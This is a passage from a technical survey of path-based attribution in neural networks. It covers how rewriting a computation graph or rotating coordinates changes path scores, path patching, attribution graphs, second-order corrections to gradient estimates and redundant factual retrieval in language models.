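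Some recent methods use paths internally but output a simpler explanation. *FSX* (2026) first identifies the message flows that matter most to a graph network's prediction. It then gives more credit to nodes that help complete those flows, and its explanation is a score for each node.

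## How the choice of graph changes the paths

The other path measures, like the strongest path's score, depend on how one writes out the calculation. The same function usually has many equivalent forms, each with its own graph and paths.

### Three ways to write one function

The function f(x, y) = e^x + (x − y)y depends on y only through its second term, which has at least three equivalent forms:

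$$(x-y)\,y \;=\; xy - y\cdot y \;=\; \frac{x^2}{4} - \left(y-\frac{x}{2}\right)^2$$

At x = 2 and y = 1, the paths from y are as follows:

- In (x − y)y, the direct path to the multiplication contributes 1, and the path through x − y contributes −1.
- In xy − y·y, the path through xy contributes x, which is 2. The product y·y uses y twice, and each use contributes −1.
- In the third form, y feeds only y − x/2, which is 0 at this point. The slope of a square is 0 there, so the single path contributes 0.

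| Form | Paths from y | Sum | Z | Path entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x − y)y | 1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 0.693 |
| xy − y·y | 2, −1, −1 | 0 | 4 | 1.040 |
| x²/4 − (y − x/2)² | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The entropy is undefined in the last row because it requires dividing by Z, which is zero there. The entropy in the second row depends on how the graph represents squaring. If squaring is a single step, the two paths with value −1 become one path with value −2, and the entropy falls to 0.693.

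The three forms also disagree when the derivative isn't zero. For example, at x = 4 and y = 1, the derivative is 2 and the cancellation ratios are 0.5, 0.33 and 1. The third form has only one path from y, so it can't show cancellation at any input.

A graph can also add unlimited cancellation. Adding 100y to a function and then subtracting it leaves the function unchanged but raises Z by 200. Drawing the whole function as a single step instead makes Z equal to the size of the derivative. If the derivative is not zero, we can therefore choose a graph to give any cancellation ratio between 0 and 1.

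The total stays the same because the gradient satisfies implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation lack this property, because they replace derivatives with ratios of finite changes, for which the chain rule doesn't generally hold. With those methods, rewriting a network can change the totals as well as the paths.

### Rotating a hidden layer

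This kind of algebra can also apply to a trained network. Its architecture is fixed, but its weights can often change without changing the function. For example, suppose a linear hidden layer has two units, with weights (1, 1) from the input x and weights (1, 1) to the output. The output is 2x, and each of the two paths contributes 1 to the gradient.

Rotating the hidden layer's coordinates by 45 degrees gives the new units (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₂ − h₁)/√2. The weights into the layer become (√2, 0), and so do the weights out of it. The output is still 2x, but one path now contributes √2 × √2 = 2 and the other contributes 0, so the effective number of paths falls from 2 to 1.

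A rotation can also remove cancellation. If the original output weights are (1, −1), the two paths contribute 1 and −1. After the same rotation, the input weights are (√2, 0) and the output weights are (0, −√2), so both paths contribute 0 and Z falls from 2 to 0.

In general, let A be the matrix of weights into a linear layer and B the matrix of weights out of it. For any invertible matrix M,

$$(B M^{-1})(M A) = BA$$

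Suppose a linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix A and then by a matrix B. Replacing these with MA and BM⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, can change every hidden unit but leaves the output the same. For any one input and one output, some rotation M puts the input's whole contribution to the output on a single path. The same rotation generally won't do this for the other inputs.

### Which coordinates can change

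A nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately removes most of this freedom. If the hidden values are (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we rotate the values first, they become (0, −√2), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and rotating back can't recover the 1. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) says more generally that elementwise functions, biases and LayerNorm (a common rescaling step) depend on a particular choice of coordinates.

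We can still rewrite a ReLU layer in some ways without changing the function the network computes, but these rewrites don't affect path scores. Reordering the neurons only reorders the list of paths. Doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves each path's product unchanged. The gates of an LSTM also act on each unit separately, so the two units that Lu and colleagues found in the second layer aren't an arbitrary choice of axes.

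A transformer's layers use matrices to read from and write to the vector carried by its skip connections. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, therefore conclude that rotating this vector, along with every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behavior. *ARO* (2026) explains that this holds exactly for models with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the typical size of its entries, provided that every layer uses the same rotation.

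However, RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, which restricts how the vector can be rotated. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that while these gains stay separate and distinguish the coordinates, the only rotations or reflections allowed are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. Folding the gains into the neighboring weights allows all rotations again.

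Reordering coordinates or flipping their signs changes how a path is labeled but not what it contributes. Sweeney relabeled the coordinates of four language models and ranked the coordinates by gradient times activation. The outputs stayed the same apart from rounding, but none of the ten highest-ranked coordinate numbers matched the originals until Sweeney translated the labels back, after which all ten matched. A statement such as "the path runs through coordinate 17" therefore describes one stored copy of a model.

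Queries and keys can be changed even more freely, because attention uses only their products. *GradMetaNet* (2025) notes that multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix, and the keys by its inverse transpose, leaves the attention weights unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes a similar freedom for values and the matrix that follows them.

This is another reason to doubt the lead of keys over values in BERT, which Du and colleagues measured by comparing single strongest paths. Each attention head's key in BERT holds 64 numbers. If 64 paths through a key contributed 1 each, a change of coordinates could combine them into one path contributing 64 without changing any prediction. The same could be done independently to the value, so the lead could depend on the choice of coordinates.

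A change of coordinates doesn't alter the contribution of a whole vector or component. If a small change δ in a vector affects the output by ℓ · δ, a change of coordinates M turns δ into Mδ and ℓ into (M⁻¹)ᵀℓ, so their dot product stays the same. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, proves this for any division of a layer into blocks, as long as the change of coordinates doesn't mix the blocks. In the rotation example, the total is 2 in both coordinate systems (1 + 1 and 2 + 0). Where coordinates are arbitrary, comparing whole keys with whole values is safer than comparing the numbers inside them.

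One can also draw the graph without the arbitrary coordinates. Elhage and colleagues multiply the query matrix by the key matrix, and the value matrix by the output matrix. Running a model this way would be very slow, but the result is mathematically identical and no node is left for a rotation to act on. For a one-layer attention-only transformer, they then expand the product of layers into a sum with one term for the direct path and one for each attention head.

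### Coarse and fine paths

A simpler choice is how much detail to include in the graph. Lu and colleagues left out intermediate products, such as the LSTM's forget gate times the old memory, because these add steps to existing paths without creating new ones. Extra detail changes path scores when it splits one path into several.

When a finer graph splits a path into several, the original path's contribution is the sum of theirs. Suppose a coarse graph has two paths, contributing 5 and 3, and a finer graph splits the first into paths contributing 105 and −100. The total is 8 in both graphs, but Z, the sum of the absolute values of the contributions, rises from 8 to 208. Splitting paths cannot lower Z, because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. A cancellation ratio from a coarse graph is therefore an upper limit on the ratio in any refinement of it.

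Entropy can rise or fall when a graph is made finer. Four coarse paths with a value of 4 each have an entropy of 1.386. If a finer graph splits the first into paths with values of 1,002 and −998, these two dominate Z, and the entropy falls to 0.73 even though there are now five paths.

Circuit-finding methods usually give each connection one score for all token positions, so their graphs are coarse in this sense. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measured how much cancellation between positions this hides in several language models. Adding the scores with their signs gave 87% to 93% of the total from adding their absolute values, so cancellation removed the other 7% to 13%. This comparison can't detect cancellation between paths at the same position.

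### Reinforcement and cancellation in the same image

Shu's study, a November 2026 preprint by an independent researcher, measures how the choice of grouping changes the apparent amount of cancellation. If t is one component's contribution to a change in the output, Shu calculates

$$R = \frac{\left(\sum t\right)^2}{\sum t^2}$$

If the signs were random, R would average 1. Shu therefore calls values above 1 reinforcement and values below 1 cancellation.

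In one experiment, Shu used a network that identifies cat and dog breeds. Shu altered the background of each of 444 photos and calculated how much each of the 512 channels in the final layer contributed to the change in the predicted breed's score. The average R for the channels was 9.26. When Shu sorted the channels into two groups by whether their weight for that breed was positive or negative, the average R fell to 0.91. In 248 of the 444 photos, R was above 1 for the channels and below 1 for the groups.

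Suppose, for example, that five contributions are 2, 2, 2, −1 and −1, which add up to 4. Taken separately, they give R = 16/14 = 1.14. Grouping them by sign gives 6 and −2, which lowers R to 16/40 = 0.4 because the total is still 4 but the sum of squares rises from 14 to 40.

The cancellation ratio in this example is 4/8 = 0.5 both times, because the grouping combined only contributions with the same sign. R gives different verdicts because it also depends on how many components share the influence:

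$$R = (\text{cancellation ratio})^2 \times \frac{Z^2}{\sum t^2}$$

The last factor is another kind of effective number of components, and it equals n when there are n contributions of equal size. If all 512 channels contributed equally in size, an R of 9.26 would correspond to a cancellation ratio of only 0.13. "Reinforcement" here means that the channels agree more than they would if their signs were random, which can happen even when a great deal of their contribution cancels.

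The result for the two groups also depends on how Shu divided the contributions. Randomly dividing the same 512 contributions into groups of the same sizes gave an R of roughly 1.7, about 0.79 higher than with Shu's division. This is good evidence that the sign of the weights separates channels that oppose each other, and it shows that merely having two groups doesn't produce cancellation.

### Splitting a transformer into four kinds of path

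Shu also divided the paths through transformers by the kind of layer they use. If A and M are the local derivatives of one attention layer and the feedforward layer (or MLP) after it, the derivative across both is

$$(I + M)(I + A) = I + A + M + MA$$

The terms are a bypass path through the skip connections alone, an attention-only path, an MLP-only path and a mixed path. With many layers, four derivatives are enough to separate the same four groups. Let T be the full derivative, T₋A the derivative with attention blocked, T₋M the derivative with the MLPs blocked, and T₀ the derivative with both blocked. Then

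- bypass = T₀
- attention only = T₋M − T₀
- MLP only = T₋A − T₀
- mixed = T − T₋A − T₋M + T₀

The mixed group contains every path that goes through at least one layer of each kind, in either order.

On 1,024 photos of birds, this split gave an average R of 0.284 in the vision transformer ViT-B/16 for changes in the direction that background edits produce. The mixed paths largely opposed the others. Random directions gave 0.277, so the cancellation wasn't noticeably specific to backgrounds. When Shu instead split the same derivative between earlier and later layers, R for the background direction rose to 0.409.

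Splitting a group can also expose cancellation within it. In two small language models, Shu compared R for a direction that encodes a relation between two people's attributes with R for random directions. With the four-way split, R was lower for the relation direction than for random directions, by 0.03 in Qwen2.5 and 0.05 in Llama 3.2. Separating a chosen set of neurons in the last MLP from the rest widened these gaps to 0.11 and 0.17 but did not change the total derivative. Shu chose the neurons on separate data, and random sets with similar total strength widened the gaps much less.

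### Weakening the opposing units

Drawing the graph differently can create or remove cancellation between paths, but it can't change what happens when someone alters the network. If a group of units really opposes an effect, weakening that group should make the effect larger. Shu selected groups on one set of inputs and tested them on others by applying a 10% reduction to only the part of their activity that the edit had caused.

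In both language models, weakening two attention heads that opposed the edit increased its effect, and weakening two that supported it reduced the effect. The changes were small, at most 0.0002 in the output score. When Shu swapped words in the prompt instead of adding an artificial direction, the changes had the same signs but were much larger. Weakening the opposing heads then increased the effect by 0.018 in Qwen2.5 and 0.070 in Llama 3.2.

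Whether Shu's test showed an effect depended on how the neurons were grouped. In one layer of ViT-B/16, a group of 384 neurons with neighboring index numbers had no clear effect, while 384 scattered neurons, chosen because they opposed the edit, increased the effect by about 0.0003. Neurons in an MLP can be in any order, so there was little reason to expect neighbors to act together.

Even when the graph is fixed, whether a unit or path opposes an effect also depends on the output score. Shu scored the same run of ViT-B/16 with two comparisons between bird species. Weakening one group of neurons increased the average effect of a background edit on the first comparison and reduced it on the second. Weakening another group did the reverse.

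### Choosing a graph

The most common response is to use the architecture's own components as nodes. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (2023) points out that the computation graph of a feedforward network has an unambiguous definition. The network also computes the value of each node, so a researcher can change one and observe the result, but nobody can hold y − x/2 fixed in a network that never computes it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) supports using individual neurons as nodes, since a graph is easier to study if few of its nodes matter.

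An architecture doesn't fully determine the graph. Standard code stacks the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one matrix, which suggests one node per layer. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own block of the matrix and adding the results, which suggests one node per head.

Training seems to favor some coordinates, although the mathematics doesn't single any out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) studied a transformer with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the skip-connection vector's 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, which wouldn't happen if information were spread over random directions. The likely cause is the training algorithm, Adam, which scales the update to each weight separately. Yet rotating a trained model hardly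 changed its loss, and models trained with built-in rotations performed just as well. We may therefore learn something about training from the favored coordinates, but the model doesn't need them.

Another response is to replace neurons with learned features, which are directions that a second model finds in the activations. Rotating the skip-connection vector and the features together leaves the features' activations unchanged, which removes one source of arbitrariness. Features are also often easier to interpret than neurons. But the graph now depends on a second round of training. Sweeney cites a 2026 paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title reports that sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features, learn different features from the same data.

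Graphs of features also leave out part of the original calculation. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), these graphs replace each MLP with an approximation and add an error term specific to the input. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), one common version also freezes the attention patterns, which removes all paths through queries and keys. The review also notes that the circuits researchers interpreted in an influential earlier study of feature circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) learns components of the weights instead, but acknowledges that nobody could compute the model's output from the resulting graph without the original model.

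A more cautious policy is to report only findings that hold across several graphs, such as BERT's use of skip connections, on which two different searches agreed. Repeating a search is worthwhile even within one graph. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reran a standard circuit search, changing only the order in which the search considered the attention heads in each layer, and the resulting circuits varied substantially.

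Someone still has to decide which graphs are reasonable, because if the policy counts every equivalent graph, including those that add 100y and subtract it again, only the total is the same in all of them. Agreement between the chosen graphs is also weak evidence if they share the same arbitrary coordinates. The policy can also discard correct findings. The opposition within the MLPs of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 was much less visible in the coarse graph, but weakening the chosen neurons on new inputs confirmed that they opposed the edit.

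The remaining option is to accept that a path score is relative to a graph. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) takes this position for a different kind of graph, which describes how a model's input features cause each other. It requires two models with the same function to get the same scores under the same graph, and says that changing the graph "is meant to change attributions". Defining scores relative to a graph makes every score exact and removes the conflict with implementation invariance. But while people can settle disagreements about a causal graph because it can be wrong about the world, the three forms of (x − y)y are all correct, so mathematics alone gives no reason to prefer one set of paths.

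Accepting this also limits comparisons between networks. Shu reports an R of 0.284 for ViT-B/16 and 1.754 for ResNet-50, an image classifier without attention. Shu divided ViT-B/16's paths by attention and MLP layers and ResNet-50's by convolutions and skip connections, so the gap may partly reflect the different graphs. Swin-T, another vision transformer, had an R of 1.113. Comparing it with ViT-B/16 is more informative because Shu divided both networks' paths in the same four ways.

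## Testing path scores by changing the network

A path contribution is a derivative, so it describes the effect of very small changes. Researchers usually want to know the effect of larger changes, such as cutting a path or sending different information along it. They can measure this by altering the network and running it again, then compare the result with the path's score.

### Changing what one path carries

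Activation patching replaces a component's whole output, which changes every path through that component. Path patching changes what one path carries and holds the rest fixed. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used an early version to study how GPT-2 small identifies which of two people receives an object. To measure one attention head's effect on a later head, the researchers changed the first head's output, froze the other heads at their original values and recorded what the later head would compute. They then ran the model again with only that later result changed. They did not freeze the feedforward layers, so this "path" between two heads includes every route through the feedforward layers between them.

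Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of paths in any computation graph. Their running example is a network with two layers and skip connections:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. The method gives each appearance its own copy of the input:

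$$G_T(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4) = f_1\big(f_0(x_1) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_3) + x_4$$

If all four copies equal x, this is the original network. To patch the path through both layers, we set x₁ to the value x has for a contrasting input and leave the other copies unchanged. This procedure can change exactly one path, whereas Lu and colleagues blocked thousands of others when they removed a path from the LSTM.

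Suppose both layers are linear, with f₀(u) = 2u and f₁(u) = 3u. Then

$$G_T = 6x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$$

The four coefficients are the path contributions. Changing x₁ by Δ changes the output by 6Δ, however large Δ is, and changing all four copies by Δ changes it by 12Δ. In every linear graph, the effect of patching a path equals its contribution times the change in the input, and the effect of patching several paths is the sum of their separate effects.

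In a nonlinear network, a path's contribution is still the derivative of G_T with respect to that path's copy, because each copy has only one path to the output. Path patching therefore agrees with the path score for small enough changes. Larger changes to one path can alter the slopes along that path and along others.

### When paths multiply

Edin and colleagues give an example in which every path score is right but their sum is wrong. A query is 4X, a key is 5X, and the attention score is their product. At X = 3, the query is 12, the key is 15 and the score is 180. The path through the query contributes 4 × 15 = 60 to the derivative, and the path through the key contributes 5 × 12 = 60. If X falls from 3 to 0, the gradient predicts that the score will fall by 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true amount. Path patching shows where the error comes from:

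| Where X falls from 3 to 0 | Fall predicted by the gradient | True fall |
|---|---|---|
| Query path only | 180 | 180 |
| Key path only | 180 | 180 |
| Both paths | 360 | 180 |

The predictions for single paths are exact because the score is proportional to the query when the key is fixed, and vice versa. But once the query is zero, the score is zero and changing the key has no effect. Whichever path we change first therefore accounts for the whole fall in the score. Averaging over the two orders gives each path 90, the same as halving the gradient, as Edin and colleagues do.

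Halving the gradient is exact here only because the new value of X is zero. If X falls from 3 to 2, the score falls from 180 to 80, a drop of 100. The ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 120 and the halved gradient predicts 60, so halving makes the estimate worse.

Adding a second-order term gives the right answer for both changes. The score is 20X², so its second derivative is 40. If X falls by 3, the estimated change is −360 + ½ × 40 × 3² = −180, and if it falls by 1, the estimate is −120 + ½ × 40 × 1² = −100. The added term comes from the query and key changing together, so it belongs to the pair of paths and doesn't appear in any list of single-path contributions.

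### Testing an explanation of induction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test a well-known account of induction, a language model's tendency to repeat a sequence from earlier in its input. For example, GPT-2 predicts "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". In this account, one attention head records at each token which token came before it. An induction head in a later layer uses these records to find the token that followed the earlier "N", and copies it.

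The researchers studied a two-layer attention-only model using 100,000 texts. The standard account of its two induction heads implies that the query and value read their tokens directly and that the key depends on the previous-token head. They sent information from other texts along every path into the induction heads that this account treats as unimportant, and measured how much the loss changed on each token. They scored the account at 100% if the loss did not change and at 0% if it changed as much as when they replaced the information on every path through the induction heads.

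They then revised the account to let the query and value also read their tokens through the first-layer heads. In the revised account, the key can use all the first-layer heads, but only for information about the immediately preceding token.

| Part of the account tested | Standard account | Revised account |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
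| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The standard account identifies heads that matter, but the paths it lists explain less than a third of the effect in this model. The unexplained shares are 35.9%, 51.3% and 46.7% when measured separately, which sum to 134%, but 71.8% when measured together. Interactions like the one between query and key could produce this gap. It could also arise without any interaction, because the measure takes absolute values. If two patches push the loss on a token in opposite directions, the size of their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate sizes.

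Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also discuss averaging the signed changes in loss before taking the absolute value. This can remove effects irrelevant to the behavior under study, but it lets errors on different texts cancel, so a poor explanation can look good.

### Attribution graphs

Path patching tests paths that a researcher has already proposed. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues developed for language models, help researchers find candidates. Each graph describes how a model processes one prompt, and most of its nodes are learned features. The method prepares the model in three steps:

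1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to predict the outputs of the model's feedforward layers from features that are mostly inactive. A feature reads the model's running vector at one layer and can contribute to the feedforward output there and at every later layer.
2. Run the prompt and add an error node wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real output.
3. Hold the attention weights and the scaling factors used in normalization at their values for this prompt.

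The result reproduces the model's activations exactly on that prompt. The only nonlinear step left is the one that decides whether each feature is active. Between features, every effect is linear, so the link from feature s to feature t is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where a_s is the activation of s, and w is the sum of all the paths from s to t that use only skip connections and the frozen attention heads. Adding the links into a feature gives the input to its activation function, apart from constants. Each link is already a total over many paths, so contributions through different attention heads can cancel inside it.

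The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the model using this transcoder without error nodes or frozen attention, its top next-token prediction matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. The graph therefore relies substantially on error nodes when it reproduces the original model exactly.

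### Adding up the indirect routes

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. To decide which nodes to keep, the researchers rank them by influence, the unsigned sum over all direct and indirect paths to the output. The rescaled links form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. As with derivatives, the powers of A add up paths of each length:

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

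Subtracting I removes the path of length zero from each node to itself.

Take three nodes: a token x, a feature u and the output y. The token adds 2 to the feature and 6 to the output, and the feature adds −2 to the output, so y = 6 − 2 = 4. Only one link enters u, so its rescaled value is 1. The links entering y become 6/8 = 0.75 and 2/8 = 0.25. With rows and columns in the order x, u, y,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.75 & 0.25 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

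and all higher powers are zero. The token's influence on the output is 0.75 directly plus 0.25 through the feature, which makes 1. The feature's influence is 0.25.

The token's score has to be 1 here because every route to y starts at x. In a real graph, some routes start at error nodes, so the total influence of the tokens measures how much of the graph leads back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.61 with cross-layer features and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

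Removing u would raise y from 4 to 6, but the feature's score of 0.25 doesn't show that it lowers the output. The original links still have their signs, but the ranking that determines which nodes to keep doesn't use those signs.

The powers of A also give the average path length, which is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25 links in the example. Cross-layer features reduced the average from 3.7 links to 2.3. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a chain of seven links through features for Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version replaced this chain with features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the original model may actually have strengthened the signal layer by layer.

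### What the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues show what an attribution graph misses when the attention weights are frozen. Their example text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended there because "Aunt" came just before. In the standard account of induction, this information travels through the attention keys, so an attribution graph could not have revealed the gaps that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in that account.

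Error nodes have no incoming links, so every path traced back to one stops there. When a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, has features that lead it to decline a question. Recognizing a familiar name suppresses these features, so a graph of the resulting answer wouldn't normally include them.

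*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids learned features and error nodes but still freezes attention. It splits every vector into parts, such as one for each input token, and follows the parts forward through the model. It keeps each neuron's output fixed and divides it among the parts in proportion to the exponential of what each part adds to the neuron's input. The contributions add up exactly to the model's output, but they may not predict the effect of a cut. Suppose two parts add 3 and −2 to the input of a ReLU neuron, so its output is 1. The rule assigns 99.3% of the output to the first part and 0.7% to the second, but removing the second part would raise the output from 1 to 3.

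The scores can still help researchers choose what to remove. Hong and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts containing false information, which reduced its accuracy on one set of factual questions from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking the tokens that contributed most to an internal signal of untruthfulness raised accuracy to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method. The earlier method did better with both Qwen2 models on a second set of questions.

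### Intervening on the features

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing groups of features in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph has separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit route weakened and the size route stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, though by the same reasoning it should have given 92. Both results support the idea that the routes are separate, but the graph didn't predict the exact answers.

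Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions comes from the test's design. The researchers kept attention frozen during the interventions, so a direct link between two features had to behave almost exactly as the graph predicted. The test is more informative about whether a change continues through further features to the output. On 20 prompts, the influence score that includes indirect routes predicted the effect of deleting a feature better than the feature's direct link to the output did, which is good evidence for adding up the indirect routes. Because attention was frozen, the interventions can't reveal effects that depend on changes in where the model attends.

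A broader test compared how the original model and its feature-based replacement responded to the same disturbances. One layer after the disturbance, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The responses differed more in later layers, especially in size. The researchers often had to push features to negative values, not just to zero, before the model's answer changed. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, even when the graph identifies it correctly.

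Some work in 2026 has used attribution graphs to explain more than the next token. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) build a graph for the score of a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from the model's internal vectors. They then disable the features that appear only in the probe's graph or only in the next-token graph.

| Features disabled in Gemma-2-2B | Average toxicity score | Prompts where the next token changed |
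|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Only in the toxicity graph | 41.3 | 0% |
| Only in the next-token graph | 101.8 | 100% |

The paths that matter for recognizing toxicity are therefore mostly different from those for choosing the next token, even in the same run. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Disabling the features specific to the truthfulness graph changed the next token on 25% of prompts in Gemma-2-2B, and did not change the truthfulness score in Llama-3.2-1B.

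*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies the method to models that generate an image by removing noise in several steps. Each graph explains one feature at one step and can take 1,000 backward passes. To make the graphs readable, the researchers add up each feature's links over all positions in the image, which they note can hide cancellation. They tested ten interventions on sets of images, using judges who didn't know which images had been altered. One test tried to overcome the model's tendency to give an object a particular color. Changing features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone, and it destroyed the object less often than changing features that were merely active at the same time. These comparisons are stronger evidence than a few successful examples because they show that the links add information about which features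 to change.

### How far the gradient misses

Two papers from 2026 measure the gap between gradient estimates and real interventions more directly. They test whole attention heads and neurons, so each result covers all the paths through a component. Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with activation patching on 14 combinations of model and task. They took the five components with the largest true effects and divided the average error by the range of true effects. Their correction adds the second-order term from the product example, generalized to vectors:

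$$\text{effect} \;\approx\; \nabla M \cdot \delta \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta$$

Here δ is the change in the component's activation, and ∇M and H are the first and second derivatives of the output score. If the change is too large for a single estimate, the method divides it into steps and recalculates the derivatives at each step.

| Model and task | Gradient alone | One second-order step | Five steps |
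|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4% | 0.6% | Not reported |
| GPT-2, identifying a person | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, identifying a person | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, identifying a person | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, completing facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, completing facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The correction works well on several tasks, but on one of them a single step more than doubled the error in the estimate for Pythia-410M. The correction also helped little on factual tasks, where five steps removed less than a quarter of the error for all five combinations of model and task. If gradual changes in slope caused the remaining error, going from one step to five should have reduced it about 25-fold. In Gemma-2-9B the error hardly changed, so most of it must have another cause.

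Where the correction works, the error comes mainly from how later layers respond to the change. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting for the component's own curvature alone produced errors above 750%. The slopes near the start of a path are therefore of little use for predicting whether its score will stay accurate under a large change.

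A second-order term that is large relative to the first-order estimate can indicate that the estimate may be inaccurate. The ratio is 180/360 = 0.5 in the product example. In Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 identified 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. In GPT-2, this test flagged a head whose effect the gradient had underestimated by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked 7th by true effect and 27th by gradient estimate, and the correction moved it to 12th.

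The computation required for the correction limits its usefulness. According to the paper, one second-order step takes a forward pass and two backward passes for each head on each prompt. Activation patching takes one forward pass per head and gives the exact effect. The second-order term helps explain why a gradient estimate fails, but a researcher who only wants the effect of a few heads can measure it with patching.

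The median correction by Zhang and colleagues needs far fewer exact measurements. In Gemma-2-9B, they measured only 256 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer. Some of these were a sample chosen to represent the whole layer, and they used that sample to calculate the median error. The rest were neurons with large estimated effects. The method also reduced the average error in the larger Qwen3-32B, by 14% to 18% compared with spending the same time measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates.

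The correction requires a representative sample of neurons. Calculating it from the neurons with the largest estimates increased the error in eight of nine settings. The method also did little to help identify the most important neurons, because both approaches already found nearly all of the top ten. Its benefit is more accurate effect sizes for the many unmeasured neurons.

The version that learns a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts is less reliable. It worked well on factual questions, but it increased the error in average effects by 52% when Qwen2.5-7B had to identify a person. Where it helped, it took an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts to save more work than the initial measurements required.

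### Influence and necessity

Even an exact path score doesn't show how much the output would change without the path. Suppose y = max(3x, 2x) and x = 1. The path through 3x contributes 3 and the path through 2x contributes 0. But if we replace 3x with 0, the output falls only from 3 to 2, because the second path then determines the maximum. Attention self-repair is similar. A path score can also understate the effect of a change. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the only path contributes 0 at x = 2, yet setting x to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0.

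Researchers can measure what a path carries by changing it and holding everything else fixed, as in path patching. Testing whether the network can do without that path requires a separate experiment that lets the other paths respond to the change.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for alternative routes to the same fact. They used 2,000 factual prompts for each of two language models. For them, a path is a sequence of whole layers that process the vectors for a name, so it contains many paths through the computation graph. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the search works as follows:

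1. Find the earliest layer after which Merkel's vectors need no more processing for the model to answer "German".
2. Run the same prompt with Bill Gates in place of Merkel, and save the activations.
3. Send Merkel's initial vectors directly to the latest layer that still leads to "German", with Gates's activations in the layers between.
4. Repeat from that layer until the vectors are sufficient for the answer.

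To find an alternative, the researchers repeated the search without the limit from the first step, so the path could end at any layer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the first path, counting the initial vectors | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Average last layer of the first path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the second path, counting the initial vectors | 9.5 | 10.5 |
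| Average last layer of the second path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

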